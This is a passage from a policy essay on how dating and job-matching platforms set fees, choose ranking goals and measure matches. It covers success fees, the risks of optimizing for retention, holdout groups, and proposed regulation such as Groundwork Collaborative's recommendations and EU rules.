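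A refund of half the fee is barely enough here. The platform can recover the cost of refunds by raising the fee. If half of its matches fail, a fee of about $533 would bring in an average of $400 per match after refunds.

A cash refund also gives couples who are still together a $200 incentive to say they have split up. Duomelody's *Connecting Hearts Across Borders* describes an alternative, in which a member whose engagement breaks off after she has left the agency can rejoin without paying the enrolment fee again. This waiver is worth nothing to a couple who are still together, but it also costs the agency less than a cash refund would.

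### How success fees fail

A couple who marry without telling the platform avoid the fee. The platform's records show only that two users exchanged contact details and soon closed their accounts, each giving some other reason. Toracon's rules include a penalty for members who withdraw and turn out to have met the conditions for success. If a platform catches one hidden match in four, a user who would save $400 by hiding a match must owe more than $1,600 when caught for hiding to lose money on average. Cui and Hamilton suggest working with the government agencies that keep marriage records, which would be easiest for state-run dating apps like those tested in Japan and Singapore.

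The two sides can also disagree about what counts as success. Keeper, an AI matchmaking service, charges its fee if the couple marry, have a child together, live together for a year, or are still together 18 months after the introduction, or if one of them adopts the other's child. Two of these conditions require the relationship to last, so they give the client some of the protection a refund would. But a wedding triggers the fee immediately, even if the marriage later fails.

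Vice reports that Keeper usually charges about $50,000, which only men pay. Clients also pay for each introduction, and these payments count towards the total fee. Each introduction costs 20% less than the one before, and the charges stop once they add up to half the total fee. If the first introduction cost $5,000, five would bring in about $16,800, and further introductions could never raise that above $25,000. Keeper can therefore earn a lot from a client it never matches, but only up to a limit.

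Pressure to settle is harder to spot because it raises the number of successes. Toracon expects couples to get engaged within three months of their first date, or six at most. The deadline stops members from drifting, but it also makes the success fee due sooner. An agency could check whether couples who get engaged just before the deadline separate more often than the rest.

### Choosing what the system optimizes

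A company can charge the right fee and still train its system to maximise the wrong measure. If a job board trains its system to maximise clicks, the system will favour a ranking that leads a jobseeker to open ten vacancies over one that puts the right vacancy first. Tinder recently replaced revenue with conversations as a goal of its ranking, but people can have many conversations without meeting.

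Retention is a riskier goal because it can directly penalise successful matches. Kishimoto and colleagues built a system that scores each suggestion by how much it raises the chance that both people will stay on the platform. In a simulation with artificial data, it kept more users than a system that maximised matches, but produced only about 70% as many matches. In that simulation, an extra match never made anyone more likely to leave.

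A good match on a dating platform sometimes makes users less likely to return. If a user has an 80% chance of logging in next month, an unsuitable new match might leave that chance unchanged, while a very suitable one might lower it to 72% because the two may become a couple. If the other person's chances change in the same way, a system trained on retention will suggest the unsuitable match, limiting match quality even though nobody at the company intended it to.

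At Wantedly Visit, Ute and colleagues likewise counted candidates as lost if they stopped logging in because they had found a job.

### Measuring outcomes

Platforms can measure matches better by tracking what happens after people stop using them. A dating app can count couples still together six months after meeting, and a job board can count new employees still in the job after six months. Any platform can count searches that users ended because they had found what they wanted. The simplest way to find out is to ask people when they leave, as Dechant and colleagues did.

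Many leavers won't answer. If 300 of 1,000 reply and 150 of them have found a partner, the true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 15% to 85%. Persistently following up a random sample of 200 would reveal more than sending another email to all 1,000.

Who gets counted matters as much. IBJ reports a marriage rate of 54% for one of its agencies, but this covers only members who left during a certain period. If 1,000 people joined an agency and 200 left within a year, 108 of them to marry, the rate would be 54%, even though only about 11% of those who joined had married.

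Six months is also too long to wait when engineers change a ranking every week. They will need early signs, such as a second date or a second interview, and should check regularly that these signs still predict lasting matches.

### A holdout group and a record of rejected improvements

A company can measure how much its commercial goals worsen matches by setting aside a holdout group that gets the best matching it can provide, with no weight on revenue or retention. If 25% of the holdout group find a partner who is still with them six months later, compared with 22% of everyone else, the company is holding back three percentage points of match quality. About 3,100 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference of that size.

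The company should assign whole cities to the holdout group, because users in the same city meet each other. At Wantedly Visit, the researchers randomised recruiters and then measured candidates. Recruiters in the control group saw roughly 20,900 candidates, but recruiters in the other group also saw about 14,300 of them. Assigning whole cities requires more users than the simple calculation gives, because cities also differ for other reasons.

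A holdout group is cheap. If it contains 5% of users and the company earns a fifth less from each of them, the company loses 1% of its revenue.

The company should also keep a record of every tested improvement it rejects to protect revenue, with the measured effects on users and revenue and the name of whoever rejected it. This would catch the engineer who raises the weight on revenue after a good sales test. Company lawyers will object that the record could become evidence in a lawsuit, and managers might respond by running fewer tests. A regulator could reduce that risk by letting auditors read the record in confidence.

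### What Groundwork proposes

Groundwork Collaborative's *Swipe Right to Pay* (2026), a report from an American economic policy group, argues that dating apps are "bad on purpose". Much of its evidence for deliberate mismatching comes from lawsuits that never reached a finding on the point. Not all of its proposals depend on that claim, and some would change how much a good match is worth to an app.

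| Groundwork Collaborative's proposal | Likely effect on matching |
|---|---|
| 30 days' notice of price rises, with existing subscribers keeping their old price | The app can't charge current subscribers more when its matching improves |
| Clear disclosure of how paying affects the matches a user gets | Users can compare tiers by results |
| A plain account of how the ranking works | Useful if it includes any revenue or retention goal |
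| No secret cuts to a profile's visibility, except for breaking published rules | Users learn why their matches stopped |
| No hiding of the best matches behind a paywall | Removes a reason to withhold people, but may overwhelm popular users |
| One-click cancellation | The app stops earning from people who have stopped looking |
| At least 14 days to withdraw with a full refund | The app gains by saving its best candidates for day 15 |
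| Automatic refunds for unused time | A six-month plan becomes a monthly fee again |
| End-to-end encryption and deletion of data after an account closes | Better privacy, but outcomes become harder to measure |
| No charges for features based on a user's location | Little effect |

The refund for unused time conflicts with advice from Wu and Padmanabhan. In INSEAD Knowledge, they recommend a large fee covering a longer period where a commission is impractical, because a company that has already collected the money loses less when a customer leaves early. If a user pays $90 for six months and finds someone after one, the app keeps the $90. With automatic refunds, it would return $75, which is fair to the user but again gives the app a reason to delay a match.

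A full refund within 14 days has a similar flaw, which matters more as AI makes matching faster. Buyers in the EU and Britain can generally already withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days. The EU's highest court ruled in 2020, in a case about the dating site Parship, that a customer who withdraws after the service has started normally owes a share of the price based on the time used. An app would still earn little from a customer it matches in the first week.

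Easy cancellation has no such drawback. A 2010 American law requires online sellers to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. A federal appeals court struck down the FTC's stronger "click to cancel" rule in July 2025, although Groundwork blames the Trump administration for not enforcing it. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act of 2024 provides for reminders before subscriptions renew and easier ways to cancel them.

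Groundwork's clearest example of hiding matches is Hinge's Standouts, a feed of people the app expects a user to like. Users can contact these people only by sending a "rose". Each user gets one free rose a week, and three more cost $9.99. Some limit may be useful, because popular people can't answer everyone and a scarce rose shows real interest. Hinge could keep both benefits by giving everyone the same number of roses and selling none. Its revenue would then no longer depend on whom it puts in the feed.

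### Disclosure and published success rates

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires all but small online platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main factors behind their recommendations. Users learn little about what a system is designed to achieve from a list such as "location, activity and preferences". A more useful rule would make the company state whether revenue or retention affects who sees whom. Companies object that detailed disclosure helps spammers game the ranking, but a company can state its goal without revealing the exact signals it uses. Regulators could also hold the company to a public statement of its goal. In the United States, for example, the FTC can act against a company that deceives its customers.

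Published success rates would let users choose an app by its results, but only if every app measured the same thing. On a single page, Keeper says both that one in ten of its first dates leads to marriage and that one in ten has led to a long-term relationship. For the most effective dating apps, it gives rates of one in 10,000 for marriage and one in 1,000 for long-term relationships. Requiring companies to publish their success rates could also tempt them to turn away people who are hard to match, so they should have to publish how many they reject.

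The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes systems that target job advertisements or filter applications as high-risk, but not systems that recommend partners or homes. It sets duties for high-risk systems, including record-keeping and human oversight.

### Data, agents, paid placement and loyalty

Leiken (2026), in *Match Group Doesn't Want You to Find Love*, says that Europeans can ask a dating app what it knows about them, including how it has shown their profile, while Americans have almost no such rights. California and some other states do let residents see their data. EU and British law also let people move the data they have given one service to another. This would save a user from describing herself again, but the people she wants to meet wouldn't move with her, and her record of likes and messages contains other people's private information.

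Giving users' own agents access to a platform raises the same privacy problem and could also flood people with messages. The EU's Digital Markets Act is a partial model, since it requires the largest platforms, including LinkedIn, to give users, and services those users authorise, continuous access to the users' own data. A broader rule could let an agent see whatever its user can see, under the same daily limits, and forbid it from copying profiles in bulk. Platforms would still lose some sales of effort-saving features, which is a reason to expect them to oppose even this version.

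The mildest rule for paid placement is to require a label, as EU consumer law already does when a seller has paid for a higher place in search results. But a label doesn't restore the place that someone else lost, and the advertisements on the freelance marketplace reduced hiring. The estimated welfare gain from banning premium memberships there is too uncertain to justify a ban everywhere. A narrower rule would allow payments that reveal something useful, like the badge for available workers, but prevent anyone from paying to rank above a clearly better match. Such a rule matters most when an AI system shows only a few options.

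The strongest rule would be a duty of loyalty, which would require the platform to put its users' interests ahead of its own. An American buyer's agent generally owes her client such a duty. It is harder to apply to a platform that serves both sides, since an employer wants to pay less and a worker wants to earn more. Regulators could limit the duty to cases where the two sides' interests align, by forbidding a platform to pass over a match it predicts would be better for both people in favor of one that earns it more. A court could check compliance against the platform's own predictions and its records of improvements it rejected. But a company that had never tried to predict good matches would have no such records, so the duty might discourage the research that users need most.
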